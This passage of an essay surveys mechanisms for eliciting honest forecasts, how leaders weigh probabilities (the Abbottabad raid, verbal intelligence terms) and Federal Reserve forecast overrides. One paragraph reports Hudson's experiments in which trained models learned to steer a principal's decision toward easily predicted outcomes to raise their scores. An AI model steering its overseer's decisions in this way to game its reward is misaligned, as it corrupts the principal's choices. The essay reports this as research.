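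The looser standard requires only that the principal ends up with the best action and an honest forecast for that action. Othman and Sandholm found scoring rules that meet it when there are just two outcomes, one good and one bad. But Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that none of these rules is symmetric. A symmetric rule treats the outcomes as interchangeable, regardless of which one the principal prefers. The reward 1 − (o − q)² is symmetric because it rewards a correctly predicted failure as much as a correctly predicted success. If the principal always picks the action that looks best, no symmetric rule can guarantee that a lone forecaster will reveal which action is best.

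Chen and colleagues extended the stricter result to randomized decisions and to markets with many forecasters. They proved that a decision market can make honesty the best policy for every forecast only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. Any decision rule with this property will work if the principal adjusts the payments to match. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but they are of little practical use, because for any set of forecasts that lets the principal rule an action out, there is an almost identical set that doesn't.

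One way around the theorem is to prevent forecasters from seeing each other's forecasts. In a market, traders can see the current forecast and work out which action their own will bring about. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a mechanism in which forecasters report simultaneously. If none of them can tell what the combined forecast will be, each has to assume that any action might still be taken, and honesty can be strictly best even though the principal follows a fixed rule. The council could get some of this protection by asking several consultancies for sealed forecasts, but would lose it if one consultancy knew that its opinion usually determined the decision.

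### Taking the worse project on purpose

Suppose the principal picks the project with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time. To keep the forecaster honest, Chen and colleagues divide the score by the probability of the choice made. A score for the favoured project is divided by 0.95, which hardly changes it, and a score for the other is divided by 0.05, which multiplies it by 20. The larger multiplier offsets the lower probability of being chosen, so on average the forecaster earns the same as if the principal had carried out and scored both projects.

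In the example, an honest forecaster now earns 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 on average. Reporting 0% for A still makes B the favourite, but that false forecast would score only 0.40 on average, so the total falls to 1.31. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one exam question per student. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

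On average this lowers the principal's chance of success only slightly, from 60% to 57.5%. But one time in twenty the principal must go ahead with a project after paying an expert to find out that it has a 90% chance of failing. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "possibly noncredible", which seems to understate the problem. A mayor whose dice came up B would have a strong reason to roll them again, and would struggle to explain to voters why she hadn't. If forecasters expect her to roll again, they face the same incentives as in the original example. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every action has some chance, but that trust is hard to establish. Hudson adds that the principal does need to know the exact probabilities to calculate the payments, and a human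 decision-maker may not know them.

Making the bad choice rarer can leave the principal owing a much larger payment when it happens. If a score of 1 is worth $1,000, the honest forecaster usually earns less than $900, but earns $19,800 when the principal picks B and it fails. If the principal cuts the chance of picking B to one in a thousand, that payment rises to $990,000. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that passes this risk to a third party. The insurance covers the payments to forecasters, but the principal still bears the consequences of project B if it is picked.

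A principal could also rule out the intolerable options before asking for forecasts, then randomize among the rest. But she often needs the forecasts to learn which options are intolerable.

### Giving the forecaster a share

The simplest alternative is to make the forecaster want what the principal wants. Chen and colleagues suggest asking one expert which action to take and paying them a percentage of the resulting profit. The principal can then follow the advice every time, without randomizing.

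A success bonus does the same for the two-project example. Suppose the principal adds 1 to the reward whenever the chosen project succeeds. An honest forecaster now earns an average of 0.76 + 0.60 = 1.36 if the principal picks A, against 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 for B, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the principal to B. In general, the average honest reward becomes 1 + p², where p is the chosen project's chance of success, so it always rises with that chance. If the bonus is less than 1, the whole range of the accuracy score, the forecaster will still prefer the worse project in some pairs of projects that are both unlikely to succeed.

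This new reward equals 1 + 2qo − q², which is a flat fee of 1 plus 2q shares that each pay 1 if the project succeeds, minus the q² that the forecaster pays for them in total. Each additional share costs more than the one before, and a forecaster who believes the project has a 60% chance of success stops buying when the price reaches 0.60. The size of the purchase therefore reveals the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that if the principal always follows the expert's recommendation, essentially every payment rule that elicits the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

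The drawback is a loss of detail. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such a rule can give the expert a positive reason to be honest only about which action is best and how much it is worth on average. With two possible outcomes, the average determines the probability, so no detail is lost. But the rail line can have any number of riders, so the average doesn't tell the council what it wanted to know, which was the chance of fewer than 12,000. Any extra reward for getting that figure right would tempt the consultants to recommend whichever line had the most predictable ridership.

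The principal must also be able to state what every outcome is worth. A consultancy that takes 0.1% of the rail line's profit or loss would gain $200,000 on average if the line went ahead, so it would recommend building to both of the cities described earlier. That is bad advice for the smaller city, to which a loss matters three times as much. To align the consultancy's interests with that city's, the contract would have to make the consultancy lose $3 million if the line failed and gain $500,000 if it succeeded, and few firms would sign it. If the council excused firms from the losses, they would gain by recommending any line with some chance of success. The theory also assumes that experts care only about their average pay, which Chen and colleagues defend as reasonable when the sums are fairly small.

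Consulting several experts adds further restrictions. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that no expert may profit from the project's failure unless the others' information limits what that expert might know. A firm running a decision market therefore could not let traders bet against it, although pessimists in an ordinary prediction market use such bets to contribute their information. The principal also cannot simply pay experts according to how much they change her mind.

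### Experts with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers one who also cares what the principal does. A small-town mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster about rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it.

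Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, the forecaster believes it is 30%, and the kickback is $500. If the mayor pays $1,000 times the score, an honest forecast earns $790 on average. Saying 40% lowers that to $780 but brings in the $500 kickback. Boutilier proposes deducting from the payment whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor would then subtract $500 whenever she rents the hall, so saying 40% would leave the forecaster with an average of $780 in all, $10 less than an honest forecast.

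To do this, the mayor has to know about the kickback, which the forecaster probably wants to hide. Boutilier shows that a small error in her estimate of it does limited damage. If the mayor can place each of the forecaster's gains within a $10 range and always deducts the bottom of the range, a lie in this example can gain at most $10 and shift the forecast by at most ten percentage points. The forecaster would lie only when the honest figure was near 40%, where the choice of venue makes little difference to the mayor. If a large stake is hidden, the damage has no such limit. Even a large stake that the mayor knows about can be expensive for her, because a forecaster expecting a $2,000 kickback might prefer to say nothing and hope that she rents the hall anyway. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests are small or close to the principal's, or employees whom the principal can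 require to answer.

Boutilier's rule also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. The mayor can always score a rain forecast, because where she holds her ceremony doesn't change whether it rains. But if the council never builds a line, nobody can score the forecast of its ridership. A consultancy that forecasts ridership while hoping to win the line's design contract would raise both problems, because it has a stake in the decision and its forecast can be scored only if the line is built. Deducting the value of the contract would solve only the problem of the consultancy's stake.

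### Scoring against something else

When only the chosen project produces an outcome, the principal can score forecasts against something that doesn't depend on her choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes using evidence that the principal already holds. Suppose she has privately tested both projects, and that such a test comes out positive two times in three for a project that would succeed and one time in three for a project that would fail (the accuracy used in the paper's simulations). She asks the forecasters to predict her test results and scores them on those predictions. A forecaster who gives A a 60% chance of success should predict a positive test with probability 53%, and one who gives B a 10% chance should say 37%. The principal can convert these figures back into chances of success and pick the better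 project, because her choice no longer affects anybody's pay.

Forecasters must not know the test results, and their errors must be independent of the test's. If the principal's test was a survey that missed car drivers, and the forecasters know this, they will earn most by predicting the survey's flawed result. She then starts to resemble Prendergast's manager, who paid for agreement with her own rough view. A principal with no evidence of her own can pay one adviser a share of the profit to reveal what he knows, and have the others predict what he reveals. She can also get the evidence from two people by rewarding them for agreeing with each other and penalizing them for agreeing blindly. Either way, she has to prevent collusion. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations of the basic version, learning programs choosing between two actions came close to the results of a statistical model that had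 all the information. The simulations were designed to meet the independence assumption, but real consultants reading the same census may not meet it.

Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus the other's, and the principal believes the more favourable forecast for each project. Steering the principal towards an easy project now raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. If both report 0% for A, either could switch to the honest 60%, get A chosen, and beat the other by an average of 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36. Hudson proves that the principal always chooses the best action when neither forecaster can gain by changing strategy, and that among symmetric scoring rules only this kind of direct competition guarantees that result.

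The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which removes much of the reason for consulting two. Hudson, who is concerned with AI systems that influence what they predict, also tested the idea by training small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on ordinary scores became more accurate about whichever action the principal took but less accurate about the actions overall, as the two-project example suggests. Competing models kept improving on both. Hudson designed the training so that models could gain from influencing the decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often steering would arise by itself.

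Competition of this kind also pays nothing on average to forecasters who are equally well informed, so the principal would have to add a flat fee, which gives them no reason to do research. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that experts already have their beliefs and need only a reason to reveal them. Li and Libgober study how to pay for research, and show that the terms may have to change as the forecaster's opinion changes. A reward that keeps an undecided analyst looking may lead a nearly certain one to stop.

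## How decision-makers read probabilities and how much weight they give them

A principal can still misjudge an honest forecast, especially when several advisers give different probabilities. In spring 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to raid it. The agency had several clues linking the compound to al-Qaeda but no direct evidence that bin Laden was there. At a meeting in March, the head of the CIA team hunting him put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people at the meeting said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%.

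Obama reportedly complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". In the journalist Mark Bowden's account, he summed up by saying, "This is 50-50. Look guys, this is a flip of the coin." He ordered the raid anyway, and on 2 May American troops found and killed bin Laden in the compound.

### Turning a range into one number

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think that Obama's advisers had told him more than he realised. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), they argue that for anyone choosing between actions, a range of probabilities always implies a single probability. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red and in the other 80% are, but you can't tell which is which. You are equally likely to pick either urn, so your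 overall chance of winning is 60%. To bet as though it were lower, you would have to believe that you were more likely to pick the worse urn, and you have no reason to. If you found the 80% figure twice as credible as the 40% one, that would be like having two 80% urns and one 40% urn, and your chance would be 67%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser apply this to four of the figures that Obama heard. The plain average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69%. Without the 80% it is 65%, and without the 40% it is 78%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the 40% because it came from a "red team", a group whose job was to read the evidence sceptically, and the team had slanted it on purpose. The 95% is also somewhat suspect, since it came from the person running the hunt. But it is hard to get down to 50% without giving the lowest estimates far more weight than the rest.

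Friedman and Zeckhauser offer two explanations for the low figure. People often say 50-50 when a question is complicated, whatever the evidence. They also tend to shade a probability towards caution when they are unsure of it, and which direction counts as cautious depends on what they fear. An official worried about an embarrassing raid will lower the chance that the target is at home, while an official worried about a terrorist attack will raise the chance of one. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that caution should affect the decision rather than the probability. The smaller city in the rail example was right to be more careful than its neighbour, and it did so by accepting less risk, without changing the 20% forecast.

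Averaging makes sense only if the advisers have the same information. Morell said they did, and that people differed because of their past experience. His own included the mistaken estimate, nine years earlier, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When advisers know different things, the average can be badly wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. A principal who averages them gets 35%, yet each analyst would have gone higher on hearing the other's news. If the two pieces of news are independent signs of an attack, the first multiplies the odds by about 8 and the second by about 13. Together they raise the odds from 1:19 to more than 5:1, a probability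 of about 84%.

### Was Obama averaging at all?

The economist John Kay rejects this reading of the meeting. *The Point Of Probabilities*, on Kay's website, places the episode after the Iraq failure, when reforms required American analysts to express their confidence as probabilities. On this account, Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and that the percentages obscured this for everybody. He did not mean that the probability was 0.5. Obama's later description supports Kay. He said he had started getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information".

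Kay is probably right that Obama wasn't doing arithmetic, but Obama still needed some idea of how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound. If the advisers had all said 5%, he would still have been deciding without knowing, but he would hardly have called it a flip of a coin or sent the helicopters. By ordering the raid, he showed that he thought the chance was high enough to justify the risk to the troops and the quarrel with Pakistan. The difference between 50% and 69% would have changed his decision only if the lowest probability at which he would order the raid lay between them, and it evidently didn't.

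Kay's complaint is stronger when applied to how the advisers presented the numbers. A spread from 40% to 95% mixes up how likely something is with how much anyone knows about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report these separately, by giving one probability and then saying how far new information might move it, which they call responsiveness. If the chance is 69% and another week of surveillance would probably move it above 95% or below 10%, the president might well wait. If nobody expects to learn more for a year, he may as well decide today. The probability is the same in both cases, and a president who hears only five people disagreeing can't tell which case he is in.

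### Judging leaders against their advisers

Since bin Laden was there, the higher estimates were closer to the truth than Obama's. In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use this to assess Obama as a forecaster. They propose measuring relative foresight, or how well a decision-maker anticipates the consequences of a choice compared with other people who had similar information. This comparison allows for how hard the outcome is to predict. A weather forecaster in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never rains, will easily beat one on Mount Washington, where the weather is changeable, so it is fairer to rank each against colleagues in the same place.

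The measure starts from the Brier score, (o − q)², the amount that the scoring rule in the previous section subtracted from a forecaster's reward. A lower score is better. Obama's 50% scores 0.25, the CIA team leader's 95% scores 0.0025, and the red team's 40% scores 0.36. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare Obama with five estimates (40, 60, 70, 80 and 95%) and find him 0.74 standard deviations worse than the group's average. They say excluding the red team would be justifiable because it wasn't giving a sincere opinion. Without it, Obama is about 1.4 standard deviations worse than average.

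One decision is weak evidence, though. If the compound had turned out to belong to a drug dealer, which was consistent with the clues, Obama's estimate would have been more accurate than everyone's except the red team's. If 69% was a fair estimate, the chance of an outcome like that was nearly one in three. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this and compare a single decision to a hand of poker, which a good player may lose. They also concede that Obama may have sounded more doubtful than he was, to protect himself in case the raid failed.

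Obama does better as a forecaster on the Afghan Surge of 2009. His generals asked for more troops, and he questioned their assumptions through months of meetings before sending 30,000. The surge recaptured territory but did not contain the Taliban. Because Obama had been more pessimistic than his generals, Friedman and Zeckhauser count this failed policy in his favour as a forecaster, while leaving open whether he should have approved it. The evidence is weaker here because nobody is known to have put a number on the surge's chances, and one of the sources is Obama's memoir, published in 2020, when the outcome was clear. Friedman and Zeckhauser find the memoir credible because it makes him look worse for having approved the plan. Vice President Joe Biden also opposed the surge, so Obama may have had better foresight than the generals but not better than everyone else involved in the decision.

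### What "likely" means

The Abbottabad meeting was unusual because people gave numbers. American intelligence agencies normally express probabilities in words, using official scales that run from terms like "remote" to "almost certainly". In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts that it "does not condone" percentages for likelihood. The usual argument against percentages is that they make a subjective judgement look more scientific than it is.

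Verbal probabilities can be misread. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Joint Chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, said they had expected people to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouraging, and the landing failed.

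Specialists can also use probability words in confusing ways. In their paper on relative foresight, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat believed his 1973 attack on Israel was "likely to succeed", and cite an account in which he put the chance as high as 30%. In American intelligence reports, "likely" means something nearer 65%. Friedman and Zeckhauser may have meant only that Sadat was more hopeful than his advisers, which is certainly true.

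Misunderstandings like these are hard to prevent because the analyst turns a belief into a word, the reader turns the word back into a belief, and neither sees what the other did. When the psychologist David Mandel asked people what number they attached to probability terms in intelligence reports, the median answer for "likely" was 75%. Readers cannot safely rely on the official scale either, because analysts may use some phrases differently from the guidance, as Dhami (2018) notes. Vague words also benefit the analysts who use them. If an analyst has written that a coup is "possible", nobody can easily show that the analyst was wrong, which matters to anyone who might be punished for an unwelcome or mistaken estimate.

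A verbal probability term loses information even when readers understand it perfectly, because it covers a range of probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, also by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, measured this loss by rounding 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match commonly used verbal terms. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions, such as between 70% and 80%, reflected real knowledge, at least on average.

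A former Treasury adviser has described percentages being removed from advice before it reaches ministers. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. When it happens, the minister gets a word in place of the number, chosen by someone who didn't make the forecast, and the forecaster may never find out.

### Do numbers make readers overconfident?

The case for words depends on the claim that readers will trust a number too much and act rashly on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers on advanced courses, and on a larger group recruited online. Participants read invented proposals, such as a mission to rescue hostages, and rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they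 supported waiting for more information. Some participants, chosen at random, read the probabilities in words, such as that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, while the rest read them as percentages, such as a 65% chance.

People tended to be more cautious when they saw probabilities as numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage proposal, average support for the mission was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online participants were also less willing to act when they saw numbers. The effect was weaker among the other 208 officials, who read all three proposals, and their average support fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

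It is less clear why numbers made people cautious. Friedman and colleagues suggest that explicit probabilities stop readers from glossing over uncertainty. But the effect may instead come from the percentages the experimenters chose to replace the words. If many readers take "likely" to mean 75%, as Mandel's did, then those who saw the word pictured a safer mission than the experimenters intended, and those who saw 65% would have been right to support it less. The largest drops in support came in the versions that used "likely" for the hostages' location, which fits this explanation, though those versions differed in other ways too.

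In a second experiment, participants made the estimates themselves, again using either words or percentages to give the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Those who used percentages were more prone to unjustified certainty, especially if they were poor at the task. An agency that switched to numbers might therefore get clearer estimates but worse ones from its weaker analysts, unless it also trained them.

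### How well officials judge probabilities themselves

Most decision-makers also have an opinion before the forecast arrives. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) provides the largest public dataset on how accurate such opinions are. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made over 60,000 judgements about whether statements were true. A typical task was to estimate the chance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

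The officials were far too sure of themselves. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

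Officials also leaned towards believing the claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance that Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind, the average total was 110%. A president who asks "How likely is it that he's in the compound?" may therefore start with a slightly higher estimate that he is there than one who asks how likely it is that somebody else lives there. Asking for the probability of each of the main explanations at the same time is safer.

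Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and looking at a graph of the results. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from giving less certain answers. This is impressive for two minutes' reading, but the trained officials still did worse than someone answering 50% every time. They also took only one survey, straight after the training, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasts.

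These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably think harder about real decisions. A few of the questions were forecasts, and officials were, if anything, more overconfident on those. They were also overconfident when they answered in words, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Professional analysts following their normal procedures can be underconfident, as they were in a study Friedman cites of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts. An overconfident minister who receives an underconfident estimate has two bad reasons to stick with his own view.

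### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists study this by asking people for an estimate, showing them somebody else's, and asking again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a minister thinks a policy has an 80% chance of success, an adviser says 30%, and the minister then settles on 65%. The minister has moved 15 of the 50 points between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the minister hadn't moved at all and 1 if the minister had adopted the adviser's estimate.

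If the adviser had also said 80%, the measure would be undefined, because the distance between the two estimates would be zero. Yet the minister might have come away much more confident. The measure also requires the first estimate, which principals seldom write down. Nobody can calculate it from Obama's 50-50, because he said that after hearing the advice.

In experiments on advice-taking, people often move only about a third of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger named this tendency egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). They attributed it partly to the fact that people know the reasons for their own opinion but usually not the reasons for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. They also found that people formed opinions of advisers quickly, and that an adviser could lose a good reputation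 more easily than gain one.

Giving an adviser's forecast too little weight loses more accuracy when the adviser is better than the principal. Suppose the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The best weight on the adviser's forecast is then 0.5, which halves the principal's average squared error, while a weight of 0.3 still reduces it by 42%. Now suppose the adviser's average squared error is only a quarter of the principal's. The best weight is 0.8, which reduces the principal's error by 80%, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it by only 49%. Principals usually commission forecasts from specialists, so the habit of moving only about a third of the way toward advice matters more for these forecasts than for a colleague's opinion.

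Decision-makers can also be right to give a forecast little weight. The mayor who knows about the confidential hospital agreement should move very little towards a forecast that leaves it out. The experiments mostly use general-knowledge questions, on which participants have no such private information, so they can't show how often decision-makers discount advice for good reasons. Finding that out would require field evidence on how overridden forecasts compared with what happened.

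### Power and advice

People who commission forecasts tend to be powerful, and power may itself make people take less advice. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), by Kelly See and colleagues, reports four studies of this effect. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how much advice they took. In the second, participants rated their own power and completed an advice-taking task. In the last two, the researchers manipulated participants' power. In all four, people with more power took less advice, and greater confidence seemed to explain part of the link. In the fourth, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate answers.

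The first two studies can't establish that power was the cause, because a manager may have risen through good judgement and so have less need of advice. The experiments avoid that problem, but an hour of feeling powerful in a laboratory may not resemble running a ministry.

Related experiments have also replicated poorly. A common method is to have some participants write about a time when they had power over somebody, and others about a time when somebody had power over them. One well-known study using this method found that recalling power made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated it at 20 universities and online for *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found essentially no effect. The study measured perspective-taking, not advice-taking, so the failed replication doesn't refute See and colleagues, but it makes their laboratory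 evidence less secure. Their evidence from real workplaces is only correlational.

In experiments that Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick reported in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), most people gave experts more weight than novices, but people who felt powerful discounted both alike. In 2025, Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies it, and the investigation's conclusions are not evidence against her co-authors. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the 2012 paper until an independent team has repeated the experiments. The more modest claim that powerful people tend to take less advice doesn't depend on it.

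### Does paying for advice make people use it?

A principal who has paid $2 million for a forecast might take it more seriously than one who got it free, if only to avoid feeling the money was wasted. The most direct test is another paper by Gino, *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?* (2008), which reported that people gave more weight to advice when they had paid for it than when the same advice was free. Gino was the sole author, so this paper needs independent confirmation at least as much as the 2012 one.

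Ordinary business records can't show whether paying for a forecast makes clients give it more weight, because clients choose what to buy. A firm that pays for a forecast probably trusted the forecaster already and would have given the advice more weight whatever the price. Feldman and March's observation that organisations order reports and don't read them also counts against any simple effect of payment. An official spending a department's budget may not feel the loss that people feel when they spend their own money, and someone who bought a report just to have it on file doesn't need to read it.

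Even if paying for advice does lead people to give it more weight, it would do so regardless of the forecast's quality. This would help a principal who usually gives a good forecaster a weight of only 0.3, but it would harm the council that paid for a ridership forecast from a firm whose 20% ought to be read as 40%.

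## Whether overriding a forecast makes it more accurate

Testing whether principals make forecasts more accurate by changing them requires records of the original forecast, the revised forecast and the outcome. Central banks and manufacturers have these records. Employers and courts have only partial records, because their decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

### Two ways to score an override

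The simpler measure is forecast value added, which is how much changing a forecast reduces its error. Suppose a computer model forecasts sales of 100 units, a manager raises this to 130, and the company sells 110. The model's error was 10 and the manager's was 20, so the forecast value added is −10. A company can average this figure over thousands of forecasts.

The manager in this example did know something. Sales were higher than the model's forecast, as he expected, but he raised it too far. Economists use a regression to detect partial knowledge like this. They collect many past cases and find the numbers a, b and c that make this formula fit the outcomes best:

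outcome = a + b × (original forecast) + c × (principal's forecast)

If b is 1 and c is 0, anyone who has the original forecast can ignore the principal's. If b is 0 and c is 1, the principal's forecast includes everything useful in the original and may add to it. A principal who sees the original first should be able to at least match its accuracy by copying it.

The two measures are connected. If a is zero and the weights add up to 1, then c is the share of the principal's changes that the outcomes bear out on average. The manager moved the forecast by 30 units and 10 of them were justified, so in his case c is 1/3. Overriding changes the average squared error by

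(1 − 2c) × (average squared size of the change)

which is a reduction only if c is more than 1/2. For the manager it comes to 1/3 × 900 = 300, the difference between his squared error of 400 and the model's of 100. An override can therefore contain real information and still make the forecast worse. If the manager's changes were typically one-third right, the company would do best to accept a third of each one, which here would have given exactly 110.

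### The Federal Reserve's committee and its staff

The best-known use of the regression concerns the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. About a week before each meeting, the Federal Reserve's staff economists give the committee a detailed forecast, which stays secret for five years. Twice a year the members also make their own forecasts, which go to Congress. They can see the staff's forecast when they do this, and they have about a week after the meeting to revise their numbers, so they also have slightly newer data.

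Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, compared the staff's and the committee's forecasts with what happened between 1979 and 2001. The combination that best predicted inflation put a weight of 1.10 on the staff's forecast and −0.10 on the committee's. For unemployment, the weights were 0.97 and −0.03. Someone who had the staff's forecasts of these two variables would have gained nothing from the committee's. For growth, the weights were 0.25 and 0.63, but the two forecasts were so similar that neither weight was reliably different from zero.

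The weight of −0.10 is imprecise. It is based on only 68 forecasts, and the usual margin of error runs from about −0.8 to 0.6, which includes values at which the committee's changes would have been worth making. When Romer and Romer allowed for the overlap between forecasts and their different horizons, the estimate fell to −0.38, with a range of roughly −0.9 to 0.1. The average squared errors for inflation also favour the staff, at 0.71 against 0.89 for the committee, a gap too large to put down to chance. The differences for unemployment and growth were small. Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, used the same data and called the result a tie, since the staff did better on inflation, the committee did better on growth, and unemployment was too close to call. They concluded that neither the committee nor the staff forecasts well.

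A tie is still disappointing, because the committee had seen the staff's forecast when it made its own. The committee also seems to have acted on its own forecast. When its inflation forecast was one percentage point above the staff's, it set interest rates about 0.3 points higher than its usual response to the staff's forecast would imply, though this estimate is imprecise too.

The success of the committee's policy explains little of why its forecast looked wrong. Raising rates could have prevented inflation that the committee rightly feared, but the two inflation forecasts typically differed by about 0.3 points, which would have moved interest rates by less than 0.1 points, and none of the forecasts looked more than about eighteen months ahead.

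Romer and Romer also read the transcripts of three meetings at which the gap was unusually wide. In July 1979 members feared more inflation than the staff did and kept policy tight. In February 1982 they again expected more inflation, though the growth of the money supply seems to have mattered more to their decision. Both times inflation was closer to the staff's forecast. In February 1991 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, thought the staff's inflation forecast was too high, partly from studying companies' prices and "talking to a lot of people". He suggested that rates might have to come down further as insurance. That time the committee's forecast was closer. Greenspan may have learned something from those companies that the staff had missed, but three meetings chosen for their wide gaps can't show how often that happened.

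### Was the committee answering a different question?

Romer and Romer suggested that the staff should make the forecasts and the committee should only choose between policies. Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, replied that the committee had not been trying to forecast the most likely outcome. In their account, members know that the staff's model may be wrong, so they work out how the economy could go badly if it is, and choose a policy that would still do tolerably well. The numbers they publish describe this worst case, so comparing their accuracy with that of the staff's forecasts would not show which group forecasts better.

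Ellison and Sargent built a simple model of the economy with a committee that behaved this way, and ran the Romers' regression on the simulated forecasts. For inflation, the weights were 1.22 on the staff's forecast and −0.16 on the committee's, close to those from the real forecasts. The simulated committee's average squared error was also higher than the staff's, at 4.26 against 3.36, although the committee made sensible use of everything the staff told it. So a weight near zero doesn't prove that a committee is misusing its staff's work.

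This doesn't show that the real committee was stating worst cases. Its inflation forecasts were on average 0.13 points above the staff's, as you'd expect of a worst case, but its unemployment forecasts were 0.06 points below, which seems too optimistic for one. Ellison and Sargent answer that low unemployment combined with high inflation can be a sign of worse trouble later. Their model produces this pattern only for some settings. To match both averages, they had to assume that the committee had little doubt about how the economy changes over time and much more about its present state. Because they chose the settings to fit the averages, the match isn't independent evidence. The real committee's unemployment forecasts were also slightly more accurate on average than the staff's, which would be odd for a worst case.

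Congress received these numbers as forecasts, much as the British public took the Omicron scenarios for predictions. If members meant them as worst cases, they could have published a most likely figure as well. Ellison and Sargent concede that policymakers might not describe their work this way. They quote a looser defence from Vincent Reinhart, a former Fed official, who said that committee members "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their differing views inform the policy they choose.

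*Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, by Ricardo Nunes, an economist at the Federal Reserve, compares the committee's forecasts with those of the White House and of professional forecasters in the private sector. When either outside forecast was above the staff's, the committee's usually was too, and this pattern alone would have predicted the direction of the committee's departure from the staff more than 75% of the time. If the White House expected unemployment to be one point higher than the staff did, the committee moved its forecast about 0.4 points in that direction.

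For inflation, the professional forecasters' average squared error was about twice the staff's, and the committee's was in between. A less accurate forecast can still improve a better one if the two make different mistakes, but Nunes calculates that the committee gave the outside forecasts more weight than accuracy could justify. Nunes suggests that the committee might have done so because it is supposed to represent a variety of public views, and because forecasters often recommend weighting rival forecasts equally, since the most accurate forecaster may change over time. Nunes regards this explanation as compatible with Ellison and Sargent's. Under either explanation, many of the committee's changes did not come from knowledge that the staff lacked.

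### Later years, and what members said in the room

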